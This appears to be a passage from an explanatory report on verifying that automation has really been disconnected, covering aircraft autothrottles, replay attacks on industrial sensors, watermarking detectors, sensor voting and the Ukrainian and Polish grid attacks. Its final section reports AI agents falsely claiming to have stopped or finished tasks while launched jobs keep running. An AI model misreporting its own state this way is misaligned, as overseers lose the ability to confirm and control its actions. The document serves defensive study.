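2. **Disconnect.** Use the dedicated switch, and don't rely on force to overcome the automation. Keep a hand on the control that you are taking.
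3. **Say what has been disconnected and what you now control.** "Autothrottle off, I have the thrust levers" is more useful than "I have".
4. **Check the remaining automatic functions.** Look for anything else that can move the same equipment, and for extreme settings that the automation has left behind.
5. **Make a small input and watch the response.** The equipment should move in the expected direction, by about the expected amount, and stay there.

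The operator switches the cooling-water valve's controller to manual and says, "Level control off, I have the valve." A colleague checks whether another function, such as a high-temperature response, can still open the valve. The operator then closes it slightly and watches the independent flow meter.

How long the operator should watch depends on how quickly the automation could react. On the Turkish aircraft, the levers returned in about one second. A controller for the level in a large tank might not reopen the valve for several minutes, so a ten-second test would miss it. If the controller checks the level every two minutes, the operator should watch for at least that long, preferably while the level is in a range where the controller would normally act.

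Step 4 needs a list written in advance, because few operators can work out every interaction during an emergency. Even the designers may miss some. Rosenkrans describes a project by NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins that used software to search a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. The search was partial, but it found hidden modes and pilot inputs that had no effect.

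A small test input can mislead the operator if its effect is indistinguishable from normal variation, or if something else moves the process at the same time. The test also depends on accurate readings, since an attacker who falsifies the display can show the expected response. Specially designed test signals address that problem more rigorously. If even a small movement could do harm, as with a valve holding back toxic gas, the operator should check the disconnection at the equipment instead.

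### Spoken confirmation, displays and moving levers

Pilots commonly hand over control with a three-part exchange. One says "you have the controls", the other answers "I have the controls", and the first repeats "you have the controls". The first pilot keeps hold of the controls until the second has answered. The same exchange would suit handing over the steering on a ship or the only active console in a control room.

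Such an exchange establishes which person has control but does not show whether the automation has given it up. On the Turkish flight, saying "I have" may even have made things worse by interrupting the first officer's push on the levers. Naming each control would have made the gap easier to notice. It would also help if the person taking over put a hand on the levers before the other released them.

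Pilots often miss changes on mode displays. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of the changes, although a green box briefly highlighted each one. Dekker reports similar figures from a 2001 study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, in which pilots had still not looked at the display 20 seconds after 29–40% of changes. The share was highest for automatic changes they did not expect. Mumaw also co-wrote the paper that Rosenkrans cites for the Boeing figure, so the two results may not be independent.

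Requiring pilots to call out every change has not solved this. Dekker describes an eye-tracking study of 12 flights in which crews followed the official procedure, looking at the label and then calling it out, for only 29 of 512 mode changes. In another study, of 19 flights, crews omitted 21 of 40 callouts in busy periods. They did not drop their conversations with air traffic control in the same way, which suggests that they prioritized speech that another person needed. Busy crews might therefore omit a takeover callout less often than a routine mode callout, but these studies did not test that.

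The Dutch Safety Board nevertheless says that callouts make pilots more aware of the automation. The Turkish crew made none of the mode callouts that their airline's manual required. Saying "RETARD" aloud might have prompted a question, but it would not have told them which of the two modes was active. A label that stated the consequence, such as "THRUST HELD AT IDLE", would be better for a pilot taking over.

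Levers that move with the automation let a pilot feel what the automation is doing without looking. Boeing's airliners have them, but the thrust levers on Airbus models since the A320 stay still when the autothrottle changes the thrust. After the McCain collision, the US Navy decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

The five accidents only partly support this choice. The Turkish aircraft had moving levers, but for most of the approach the warning sign was that they did not move forward. Dekker points out that this is hard to notice, especially for a pilot who has little feel for where the levers should be. Probably nobody was holding them when they finally moved back. At Nagoya, the pilots felt strong resistance in the controls but did not learn what caused it. At Nogales, the problem was a physical lever.

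Physical feedback is therefore most useful at the moment of takeover, when a person is holding the control and expects it to stay still. A display is better for showing which function is acting and at which station. An alarm can supplement both. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suggests in its guidance that a sound may be appropriate when an autopilot has to keep holding an unusual amount of control or trim. Such an alarm could have warned the crew at Nagoya while the tailplane was still moving.

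### When there are only seconds

A crew 460 feet above the ground cannot stop to read a list. Suppose a check takes two seconds and finding a hidden automatic function saves seven. The check then saves time on average only if the chance of such a function is above 2 in 7, or about 29%. In most emergencies the chance is probably lower, so checking every time would use more seconds than it saved.

The average delay is a poor guide when one long delay can kill everyone on board, but it does show the value of checks that add almost no delay. On the 737, the buttons that disconnect the autothrottle are on the thrust levers, so a pilot can press one while pushing the levers forward. Keeping a hand there afterwards adds none. Jet engines also take several seconds to go from idle to full thrust, which leaves time to say which automation is off and look at the displayed modes.

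In an emergency of this kind, the person should therefore disconnect the automation and act in one movement, hold the control, and do the remaining checks while the equipment responds. If a colleague has already started the right action, it may be safer to let them finish than to take over. Crews can make this a habit only by practising with the automation still engaged, because a simulator exercise that starts with everything switched off omits the disconnection, which is the step that failed.

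The other four cases allowed more time. The pilot at Nogales could have compared the levers before transferring control, and the McCain's crew had about three minutes to ask each station what it was controlling. Even at Nagoya, the first officer pushed against the engaged autopilots for about half a minute.

Designers can save more seconds with one switch that disconnects everything, but that switch may also remove something the operator needs, as it did on the 737 MAX. For the cooling-water valve, it would be better for one switch to block every automatic command but leave the motor under the operator's control. A second switch could cut the motor's power if the first fails, and staff should find out in advance whether one person can turn the hand wheel against full water pressure.

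## Detecting replayed readings with test signals

Moving a valve slightly as a test confirms a manual override only if the readings on the screen are live. During Stuxnet's overpressure attack, the readings came from a 21-second recording. An operator can check the readings for signs of replay, or make a small change to the process and see whether the readings respond.

### Repeats, frozen values and impossible combinations

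Real sensor readings contain noise, which rarely repeats exactly. Suppose each reading takes one of eight values, all equally likely and independent of the one before. The chance that the next 21 readings exactly repeat the last 21 is 1 in 8²¹, or about 1 in 10¹⁹. If readings were taken once a second for a year and every 21-reading stretch were compared with every other, the chance of finding an accidental match would still be about 1 in 18,500. An exact repeat of that length is therefore strong evidence that the readings are being replayed.

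A coarse gauge gives much weaker evidence. If it shows the same value 90% of the time, the chance of an immediate repeat is about 1 in 80. The check works best on raw readings, before software rounds them for display. It misses a recording long enough to play only once, unless a separate computer has kept the original readings for comparison.

Frozen values are easier to spot. With the same eight values, ten readings in a row will all match the one before them by chance about once in a billion tries. But some systems send a new value only when the reading has changed by a set amount, and some quantities barely change, such as the speed of a healthy centrifuge rotor. Engineers therefore have to set the limit on identical readings for each sensor from its own history.

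Readings also have to agree with one another. If 40 litres per second flow into a tank and 30 flow out, the level in a tank with a floor area of 20 square metres must rise by 3 centimetres a minute. Water that flows through a cooler at 40 litres per second and warms by 5°C carries away about 840 kilowatts of heat. If the flow reading halves while the machine being cooled runs at the same load, the water should soon warm by about 10°C. If the temperature readings still show a 5°C rise, at least one reading is wrong.

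A replay of all the readings together passes this test, because the recorded values were all true at the same time. *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) describes an earlier experiment on a small water distribution plant. Researchers playing the attacker diverted water while replaying every sensor and valve signal that the detector used, and the detector raised no alarm. Someone might have caught the replay by comparing it with a reading the attackers had not recorded, such as that day's electricity use.

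### Adding a secret change

In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Bruno Sinopoli compares replaying readings to recording security video and playing it back during a break-in. A guard who doubts the picture can switch on a lamp in the room and see whether the picture brightens. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed a similar test, now called physical watermarking, for control systems. The defender adds a small, secret, random change to the control input and checks whether the readings show its effect.

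The method needs a model of the process. For a single sensor it has two lines:

xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + B·uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C·xₖ + vₖ

Here x is the controlled quantity, such as the flow's deviation from its target, and k counts time steps. The control input is u and the reading is y. A is the share of the deviation that persists to the next step, B is how strongly the input affects it, and C is the sensor's scale. w and v are random disturbances in the process and the sensor, respectively.

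A program called a Kalman filter uses the model, the past readings and the past commands to predict the next reading. The prediction error z is the actual reading minus the predicted one. While the readings are genuine, z averages zero and has a known variance, σ². The chi-squared detector squares the last T errors, divides each by σ² and adds them up:

g = z₁²/σ² + z₂²/σ² + … + z_T²/σ²

Each genuine reading adds 1 to g on average, so g is usually close to T. The detector raises an alarm when g passes a threshold, which engineers set according to how many false alarms they can tolerate.

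Without a test signal, a replay often goes undetected because the recording contains the same kind of noise as live readings, and the filter soon predicts it just as well. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, gives the condition for this. For one variable, let a = (A + BL)(1 − KC), where L is how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation and K is the weight the filter gives to a new reading. If a lies between −1 and 1, old errors die away and the detector raises alarms no more often during a replay than in normal operation. If a lies outside that range, the errors grow and reveal the replay even without a test signal.

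The defender now adds a random number with mean zero and variance s² to each command, and gives the same number to the filter. With live readings, the effect appears in both the reading and the prediction, and cancels out. A replayed reading carries the effect of an old test signal and lacks the effect of the current one. Both mismatches add to the prediction error, which accounts for the factor of 2 in the new average:

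average contribution to g under replay = 1 + 2B²C²s² ÷ (σ²(1 − a²))

If the attacker made the recording before the defender began adding test signals, there is only one mismatch and the 2 becomes a 1.

The test signal has to stay secret from whatever produces the false readings. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add the signal, so that a sensor sending false readings has no access to its value. At Natanz, malicious code in the controller falsified the readings, and it could have read any test signal the controller generated. To detect that kind of attack, the signal generator and the detector both need hardware separate from the controller.

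### A one-variable example

Salimi, Dey and Ahlén (2018), in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking*, use a one-variable system with A = 0.7, B = C = 1, and a variance of 1 for both kinds of noise. The controller is designed to minimise the average of x² + 0.4u², which penalises both deviations and heavy use of the controls. Their simulated attacker sends invented readings. The figures below are for the same system under a replay attack, which is harder to detect because recorded readings already have the right amount of noise.

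Let x be the flow's deviation in litres per second. The best filter and controller for this system have K ≈ 0.56 and L ≈ −0.52, which give a ≈ 0.08, σ² ≈ 2.27 and an average control cost of 1.38. Suppose the test signal has a standard deviation of 0.5 litres per second, so s² = 0.25. Under replay, the average contribution to g rises from 1 to:

1 + (2 × 0.25) ÷ (2.27 × 0.994) ≈ 1.22

With a rise this small, a threshold that 1% of genuine readings exceed would catch only about 2% of replayed ones, so the detector has to combine evidence from many readings.

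Salimi and colleagues do this with a running score. After each reading, the detector compares how probable that prediction error and that test signal would be together, first under attack and then in normal operation. It adds the logarithm of the ratio to the score and resets the score to zero whenever it turns negative. The alarm sounds when the score passes |ln p|, where p is the tolerable number of false alarms per reading. The average delay is then roughly |ln p| ÷ D, where D is the score's average gain per reading during an attack:

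D = ½ ln(1 ÷ (1 − λ²)) + ½(r − 1 − ln r)

In this formula, r is the variance of the prediction error under attack divided by its normal variance, here 1.22, and λ² is s² divided by the variance under attack, here 0.09. D is therefore about 0.047 + 0.011, or 0.058. The first part, about four-fifths of the evidence, comes from comparing each error with the test signal, so it is unavailable to a detector that uses only the size of the errors.

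| Standard deviation of test signal (litres per second) | Added control cost | Average contribution to g under replay | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 readings | Delay at one per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 1.08 | about 340 readings | about 680 readings |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.22 | about 120 readings | about 240 readings |
| 1.0 | 112% | 1.88 | about 27 readings | about 53 readings |

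At one reading a second, one false alarm per 1,000 readings means one every 17 minutes, which no control room would tolerate. One per million means one about every 12 days. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of p.

With the middle signal, the detector would take about four minutes to catch a replay. The flow's typical deviation would rise only from 1.14 to 1.25 litres per second, which hardly matters in a flow of 40, even though the added penalty is 28%. Four minutes may be soon enough for a large tank, but it is far too slow for a valve that has to close within seconds.

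Weaker test signals save little and can make the detection delay very long. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) found that the delay increased sharply at low signal strength in a simulated system of four connected tanks.

Comparing the errors with the test signal can also help distinguish a broken sensor from an attack. In simulations from *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017), a sensor fault triggered the chi-squared detector but not a second detector that checked for the test signal, because the faulty readings still contained it. If both detectors trigger, replay is more likely.

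### Tests on a water system and a motor

Ahmed and colleagues tried the method on a scaled-down city water network with six consumer tanks, each with a control valve and a flow meter. They moved the valves at random between 25% and 45% open. The flow hardly responded below 20% and was close to its maximum above 45%. The valves also needed time between movements, because the flow became unpredictable if a valve moved again before it had settled.

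The detector compared the spread of prediction errors in a batch of readings with the spread expected from live readings. With batches of 10 readings, it caught between 53% and 88% of the replays, depending on the tank. With batches of 250, it caught all of them at five tanks and 71% at the sixth. Batches of 500 raised the sixth tank's figure only to 81%.

These are good results from real pipes and valves, but the test was easier than a real attack might be. The replayed recordings contained no test signal. This detector might have accepted a recording made while the valves were moving at random, because the errors would have had about the right spread. A detector that compares each error with the current secret signal should reject such a recording. The researchers had also switched off the normal flow control so that the valves could follow the random pattern. The tanks received the right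 amount of water on average, which is enough for filling a tank but not for a process that needs a steady flow.

*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) compared watermarking with three older detectors, both in simulation and on a physical platform. Watermarking consistently caught attacks that the others could not identify, but it performed only about as well as they did on the researchers' measure of how much an attacker could do under each detector.

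More recent methods vary the strength of the signal. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a program by trial and error to keep the signal weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the readings look suspicious. They tested it on a small motor of the kind used in 3D printers and machine tools. During a replay, the program's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five readings.

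During normal operation, the variance of the motor's test signal peaked at about 0.009 square millivolts. Fixed signals calculated in advance for the same motor had variances of 0.04 to 0.87. A program tuned another set of fixed signals during operation. These were mostly much weaker and produced almost no alarms in simulation. No single fixed strength suited all of the motor's movements, because the right strength depended on what the motor was doing.

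DynaMark still involves a trade-off between detection and control. When Aftabi and colleagues rewarded the program only for detection, it sounded the alarm almost constantly during simulated replays, compared with about 69% of the time in the balanced version. But the signal used about 130 times as much energy and disturbed the machine about 100 times as much. The method also needs clean data from each machine to build its model, and separate tuning for each process.

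Two papers from 2026 extend replay detection to systems that the simple equations describe poorly. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* covers processes whose response is not proportional to the input. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* covers controllers that rely on camera images. Its software reduces each image to a short list of numbers and accumulates evidence that the images do not reflect the current commands.

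### A test change made by hand

An operator without any of this software can make one small setpoint change and compare the result with a written prediction. For the cooling-water valve, with the flow at 40 litres per second, the test could go like this:

1. Write down the expected size and delay, using records of earlier changes. For example, after a change of setpoint from 40 to 37, the flow reading should begin to fall within 5 seconds and settle 3 litres per second lower within 20. The water should leave the cooler about 0.4°C warmer a few minutes later.
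2. Pick the time and direction by chance, for instance by tossing a coin. Tell anyone the change could affect, but do it face to face or by telephone and not over the plant's network.
3. Make the change, wait for the flow to settle, and write down what the display shows.
4. Restore the setpoint and check that the readings return.

The prediction has to come first because a person looking for a response can easily find one in ordinary noise. If a replayed reading has a 1 in 20 chance of moving as predicted, three changes at random times would all appear to succeed about once in 8,000 tries. Unlike a proof test, this test should not follow a schedule, because an attacker who knew the schedule could record the readings from one test and replay them during the next.

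If the screen shows 37 as soon as the operator types it, the display is probably repeating the setpoint rather than showing the measured flow. Temperature is a useful second reading because nobody typed a target for it and it changes more slowly than the flow.

If the readings do not respond to the test signal, they may be old, the valve may be stuck, or something may be blocking the command. The test cannot distinguish these causes, but each is a serious problem for someone who may soon need the override, because either the display or the fallback channel is not working.

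Closing the valve completely changes the flow much more than any test, so the operator should write a prediction for the override too, as for a proof test. A replay of normal running would still show a flow of about 40 litres per second. Once the valve has closed, the operator cannot vary the flow without reopening the valve and undoing the override. So the operator should test the readings while the process is still running, if time allows, and rely on a separate sensor afterwards.

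### Processes that cannot take a test signal

Some equipment can't make small adjustments. Ahmed and colleagues note that watermarking does not suit controls that only switch on and off. Other processes can be adjusted but shouldn't be, such as a chemical reaction close to its safe temperature limit. In those cases, operators can sometimes use changes that happen anyway. For example, if a large pump starts elsewhere on the same pipe, the pressure reading should dip.

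Another option is to mark the readings without disturbing the process. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme in which a filter at the sensor alters each reading in a secret way and a matching filter at the receiving end restores it. The two filters change their settings together from time to time, so a recording made under the old settings comes out distorted. This shows only that the readings are fresh, not that a command can reach the valve. The restoring filter would also have to be outside any controller under suspicion.

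Test signals also wear out equipment. Ahmed and colleagues cite industrial air-powered valves with a life of more than 200 million movements. Such a valve would last about 380 years at one movement a minute, but only about six years at one a second. A motorised valve built for occasional use would probably wear out much sooner. Moving the valve less often reduces wear but gives an attacker more time to learn each setting.

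### An adversary who can compute the right response

An attacker can replay readings without understanding the plant. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (2016) argues that Mo and Sinopoli's detector catches only attackers who make no attempt to learn how the process behaves. An attacker who can infer a model of the process can evade the detector. In laboratory trials reported in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017), the detector's score stayed mostly below the alarm threshold when the simulated attacker had estimated the system's parameters. Changing the statistics of the test signal over time improved detection only slightly.

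Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, proves a more general limit. An adversary who can alter both the commands and the readings, and who has an accurate model of a plant whose responses are proportional to its inputs, can change what the plant does and remove the effect of that change from the readings. The controller then receives exactly the readings it would have received without the attack, including the correct response to any test signal. Making the signal more random does not help, because the real plant still responds to it and the adversary only has to hide the effect of its own commands.

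Smith illustrates this with a simulation of two irrigation canals. The adversary lowered the water in the first canal by 10 centimetres while the controller's readings stayed at the intended level. When the operator raised the target by 30 centimetres, the reading and the water both rose by 30, so the water was still 10 centimetres too low. The only visible trace was a 3-centimetre deviation in the second canal's reading for about ten minutes, which Smith considers too small to notice among ordinary disturbances.

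Such an attack is much harder than a replay because the adversary needs access in both directions and a model accurate enough for the controller to tolerate its errors. A large test change is more likely than a small one to expose the attack, since it may push the plant into a range where a simple model no longer fits. But even a disturbance made by hand at the canal would show up correctly in the readings, because the adversary removes only the effect of the false commands. To find the missing 10 centimetres, somebody would have to measure the water level with an instrument the adversary could not alter, such as a marked post in the canal.

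## Deciding what to do when indications disagree

An instrument that the system can't affect is most useful when it contradicts the screen. Suppose an operator clicks "close" for the cooling-water valve and the controller's light shows "done", but the flow meter strapped to the pipe still shows water moving. The operator has to decide what to do before anyone knows which reading is wrong.

### The chance that the override has failed

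As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, 5% of overrides fail, the light shows "done" after 99% of successes and 90% of failures, and the meter shows "not done" after 2% of successes and 98% of failures. If the two instruments' errors are unrelated once it is settled whether the override worked, 10,000 attempts produce this conflict in:

- 9,500 × 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 188 successes
- 500 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 441 failures

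The chance that the override has failed is therefore 441 in 629, or about 70%. The meter's reading alone would give 72%, so the light's "done" signal barely changes the estimate. Even with such a good meter, the chance of a false alarm is about 30%, because successes are 19 times as common as failures and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

The result depends heavily on how likely the override was to have failed before the indications disagreed. If yearly tests have kept that chance down to 0.9%, the same conflict means only a 29% chance that the override has failed. If there are signs of an intruder and the operator starts from a 20% chance of failure, the conflict raises it to 92%.

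If the fault that makes the light falsely show "done" also makes the meter show "done" one time in ten, the conflict appears in 397 failures instead of 441, and the chance of failure drops only from 70% to 68%. A shared fault matters more when both instruments show "done", as the earlier example showed.

Shared causes matter more when the operator checks a second flow meter. If that meter also shows "not done" and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, the chance of failure rises from 70% to 99%. If half of the first meter's false alarms come from something that affects both meters, such as a shared calibration error, the chance rises only to 82%.

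### Comparing the two possible mistakes

A 70% chance of failure does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Let p be the chance that the override has failed. The operator should act as though it has failed when:

p × cost of trusting a false "done" > (1 − p) × cost of acting on a false alarm

If p is the probability that the system's "done" is false, F is the loss from a false alarm, and M is the extra loss from trusting a false "done" instead of acting at once, then acting is worthwhile when p is above F ÷ (F + M).

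Suppose the operator is closing the valve because a cooler is leaking into a storeroom. Stopping the pump would also stop the water, but it would cost $2,000 in lost production. Trusting a false "done" would cost an extra $100,000 in flood damage. The operator should therefore stop the pump if the chance of failure is above 2,000 ÷ 102,000, or about 2%. At a 70% chance, the operator should stop it immediately. Even if the light were the only instrument and showed "done", the chance of failure would be 4.6%, still above the threshold. The operator could leave the pump running only if the meter also showed "done".

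Closing the block valve at Three Mile Island was easy to reverse, so a modest suspicion that the relief valve was stuck open would have been enough to justify it.

Now suppose the same pump also cools a furnace, and stopping it abruptly could injure people and wreck the furnace. The plant estimates that stopping the pump would cost $3 million, including injuries, whether or not the valve has closed. An uncontrolled leak would cost $4 million, so trusting a false "done" costs $1 million more than stopping the pump. The threshold is therefore 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. If there is a 70% chance that the "done" is false, the operator should not stop the pump.

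But the operator should not trust the light either. Someone could walk to the valve and close it by hand within ten minutes, while the leak does $200,000 of damage. The expected costs are:

- stop the pump at once: $3 million
- trust the light: 0.70 × $4 million = $2.8 million
- send someone to the valve: 0.70 × $200,000 = $140,000

If the hand wheel works only half the time and the operator has to stop the pump when it fails, sending someone still costs about $1.2 million on average. Sending someone is often better than either an emergency stop or doing nothing, but it requires a working hand wheel and a person close enough to use it.

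### Voting among sensors

If a person won't have time to weigh conflicting readings, engineers can decide in advance how many sensors it takes to trigger an automatic shutdown. In a one-of-two voting arrangement, either of two sensors can trigger it. Two-of-two requires both sensors, and two-of-three requires any two of the three.

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, explains that a false shutdown does harm beyond lost production, because operators who stop trusting a shutdown system may bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error. Many safety systems are designed to shut the process down when they lose power or certain parts fail. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that this makes untimely shutdowns more likely.

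Let m be the average chance that one sensor misses an emergency because of a hidden fault, and β the share of those faults with a common cause. The chance that the whole arrangement misses is approximately:

one of two: (4/3) × m² + β × m

two of two: 2 × m

two of three: 4 × m² + β × m

*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives the one-of-two formula in this form. The factor is 4/3 rather than 1 because staff usually test both sensors at the same time, so both are most likely to have a hidden fault just before the next test.

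Ye gives the one-of-two arrangement a false-shutdown rate twice that of a single sensor. For the other two arrangements, the rate is roughly β times the single-sensor rate, because two sensors are unlikely to fail separately before someone repairs the first. The table assumes that each sensor has 2 hidden failures and 10 false alarms per million hours, that staff test it yearly, and that 10% of faults of each kind have a common cause.

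| Arrangement | Chance of missing an emergency | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.9% | one in 11 years |
| One of two | 0.10% | one in 6 years |
| Two of two | 1.8% | one in about 110 years |
| Two of three | 0.12% | one in about 110 years |

Two-of-three voting is nearly as good as one-of-two at avoiding misses and nearly as good as two-of-two at avoiding false shutdowns, but it needs a third sensor. It would compare less well if common-cause failures were rarer. In a worked comparison in *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, without common-cause failures, two-of-three misses about three times as often as one-of-two and is about three times as likely as two-of-two to cause a false shutdown. Those differences almost disappear when 10% of failures have a common cause.

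One-of-two voting suits the storeroom, where a false shutdown costs $2,000. The furnace needs two-of-three. Two-of-two would also protect the furnace from false shutdowns, but it is reasonable only if something else would catch the emergencies it misses.

Majority voting works only among instruments that should carry equal weight. In a two-of-three vote among the controller's light, a second screen fed by the same controller and the separate flow meter, the controller's reported status would always determine the result.

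### The order of retreat

An operator who decides that the override has probably failed can stop relying on the suspect system in four stages. The early stages are quick and easy to undo, while the later ones disrupt more of the plant.

| Stage | For the cooling-water valve | Staff | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the command by another path | Use a wired switch that bypasses the controller | The operator on duty | A switch wired to the motor starter, with its own power supply |
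| Operate the equipment locally | Switch off the motor and turn the hand wheel | One trained person at the valve and another watching the flow meter | A hand wheel that one person can turn, safe access, and a radio or telephone independent of the plant network |
| Remove its energy | Stop the pump, open its breaker and lock it | A person authorised to isolate electrical equipment, and someone who knows what else the pump supplies | A correctly labelled breaker, locks and a voltage tester |
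| Isolate the surroundings | Close hand valves on either side of the leak and clear the area | Several people, and a supervisor with the authority to shut down part of the plant | Isolation valves that still move, paper drawings, and an alarm that does not depend on the controller |

Clicking "close" again on the same screen does not count as another path, and neither does using a second screen that sends its command through the same controller.

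The operator needs to remove the energy that drives the harm. Here that means stopping the pump, because cutting power to the valve's motor would leave the valve where it is, with water still flowing. Some valves, though, have a spring that closes or opens them when power fails. Before cutting power, staff need to know which kind of valve they have and whether the flow meter and room lights depend on the same supply.

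The stages can overlap. Walking to the valve may take longer than everything else, so someone should set off while the operator is still trying the wired switch. Each stage also needs a time limit. If water will reach electrical equipment in 20 minutes and stopping the pump safely takes five, the person at the hand wheel has until minute 15. After each stage, the operator checks the flow meter and ignores the light.

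Sometimes the valve has closed but the flow continues because another pipe is feeding the leak. The light and the meter are then both correct. An operator who turns the hand wheel will find the valve already shut and can go straight to isolating the area.

### Ukraine, 2015: breakers operated by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at Ukrainian electricity distribution companies watched intruders move the cursors on their screens and open circuit breakers. The intruders had taken over the workstations and disabled the keyboards and mice. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with staff, reports that the operators could still see what the intruders were doing. The operators had lost control of the equipment before they lost their view of it. The attack affected three companies and more than 50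 substations, and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

The intruders also blocked the obvious ways to recover. They changed passwords on important systems, wiped computers, and ruined the converters that carried commands to substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, notes that even a repaired workstation could not then have closed the breakers remotely. One company lost the internal telephone system linking it to its regional offices and substations. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the intruders cut the backup power to a control centre at 6 p.m., and its staff could no longer see the network at all.

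The companies had no other path for their commands, so they sent crews to operate the substations by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says they restored power in six hours. The outage at Kyivoblenergo, which lost 30 substations, lasted three hours.

That speed required people and vehicles close to the substations. If a crew needed an hour for each substation, including the drive, visiting 50 in six hours would take at least nine crews. The crews also needed breakers that worked without the control system, and a way to coordinate, because closing a breaker onto a line where someone is working could kill that person. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for such an attack but recovered quickly because their staff had experience running the network by hand. It warns that American utilities rely more on automation. A utility whose staff have never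 closed a breaker by hand should not assume it could match the Ukrainians' six hours.

The companies restored power much faster than they restored remote control. More than two months later, they were still operating substations manually. Neither field staff nor the manufacturer could repair the ruined converters, so the companies had to replace them. Sobczak and Behr add that the companies did not trust their networks enough to return to normal operation. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations day and night for manual operation would take at least 210 people working 40-hour weeks, although a company could manage with fewer if crews travelled between sites.

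SANS and E-ISAC recommend keeping spare communication devices, setting up a second means of communication, and preparing to run the grid as separate islands that staff can restore one at a time. They also advise rehearsing how to cut off remote access quickly. In an attack, operators should cut off remote access before most steps in the order of retreat, because an intruder who still has access can reopen a breaker after an operator closes it.

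### Poland, 2025: lost contact and a stopped turbine

Ten years later, grid operators in Poland lost the ability to monitor and control equipment at the same time. On 29 December 2025, intruders damaged controllers at substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer security team, states that the distribution companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating, and the Polish grid stayed stable. Britain and the European Union formally blamed Russia's security service the following July, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

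A lost connection is different from a reading of "not done". If contact is equally likely to fail whether a farm is running or stopped, losing it is not evidence either way. An operator who had just told a farm to stop would have needed other evidence, such as a reading from a power meter at the grid's end of the line or a report from someone at the substation.

These substations are normally unmanned, so a technician would have had to drive through that week's snowstorms and low temperatures to operate them locally. At some sites the intruders had also wiped the computer behind the local screen, so the technician would have had to inspect the breakers themselves to see whether they were open or closed. In two cases the intruders disabled relays that detect electrical faults and disconnect the affected equipment, so continued generation did not prove that a farm was in a safe state.

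The same morning, intruders stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says they had switched the controllers to "stop" and set a password that kept staff from restarting or reprogramming them. The stoppage began at about 7:00, and at about 7:30 staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

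This recovery depended on usable backups and people who could load them. It was also riskier than the staff knew, because the intruders remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began. They could have stopped the restored controllers again.

Maintenance was under way, so the staff reasonably assumed that a contractor's mistake had caused the stoppage. The decision rule suggests that they should still have disconnected the plant from outside networks first, provided that it could run without them. If disconnecting costs $5,000 and a second stoppage would cost $200,000, disconnecting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 2.4%.

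Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. A plant with spare controllers could load the backup programs onto the spares and keep the stopped controllers as evidence.

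## Confirming that an AI agent has stopped

Anyone standing beside the turbine at the Polish heating plant could have seen that it had stopped, but an AI agent has no moving parts to watch. It is a program that gives a language model a task and lets the model use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, until the task is finished. Someone who wants to stop an agent usually types a message to it, and the agent may reply, "I have stopped." This self-reported status is weaker evidence than most lights on a control panel.

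### What the reply is based on

A language model only produces text. A second program, often called a harness, sends the model a record of the task so far and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The harness also holds the agent's passwords, and the agent can use it to schedule jobs for later or start other agents.

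When the model writes "I have stopped", the harness may end the agent's loop, because no tool request follows. But the operating system will keep running a copying program that the agent launched ten minutes earlier, and a job scheduled for tonight will still start. The agent's statement may not correspond to any command, unlike the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island, which at least reflected a real signal to the valve.

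The reply can also be wrong even when it matches the record. Harnesses shorten long records to fit what the model can take in, so a job started in the first hour may be missing from the record by the fifth. A tool can also return "success" after ending only one of several programs.

Suppose one stop in ten leaves something running, and the agent writes "stopped" after 99% of complete stops and 95% of incomplete ones. A reply of "stopped" then lowers the chance that something is still running from 10% to about 9.6%.

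### False reports from agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes 11 cases from a live laboratory study of AI agents, and in several of them an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The agents had email accounts, chat access, file storage and a command line. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as adversaries.

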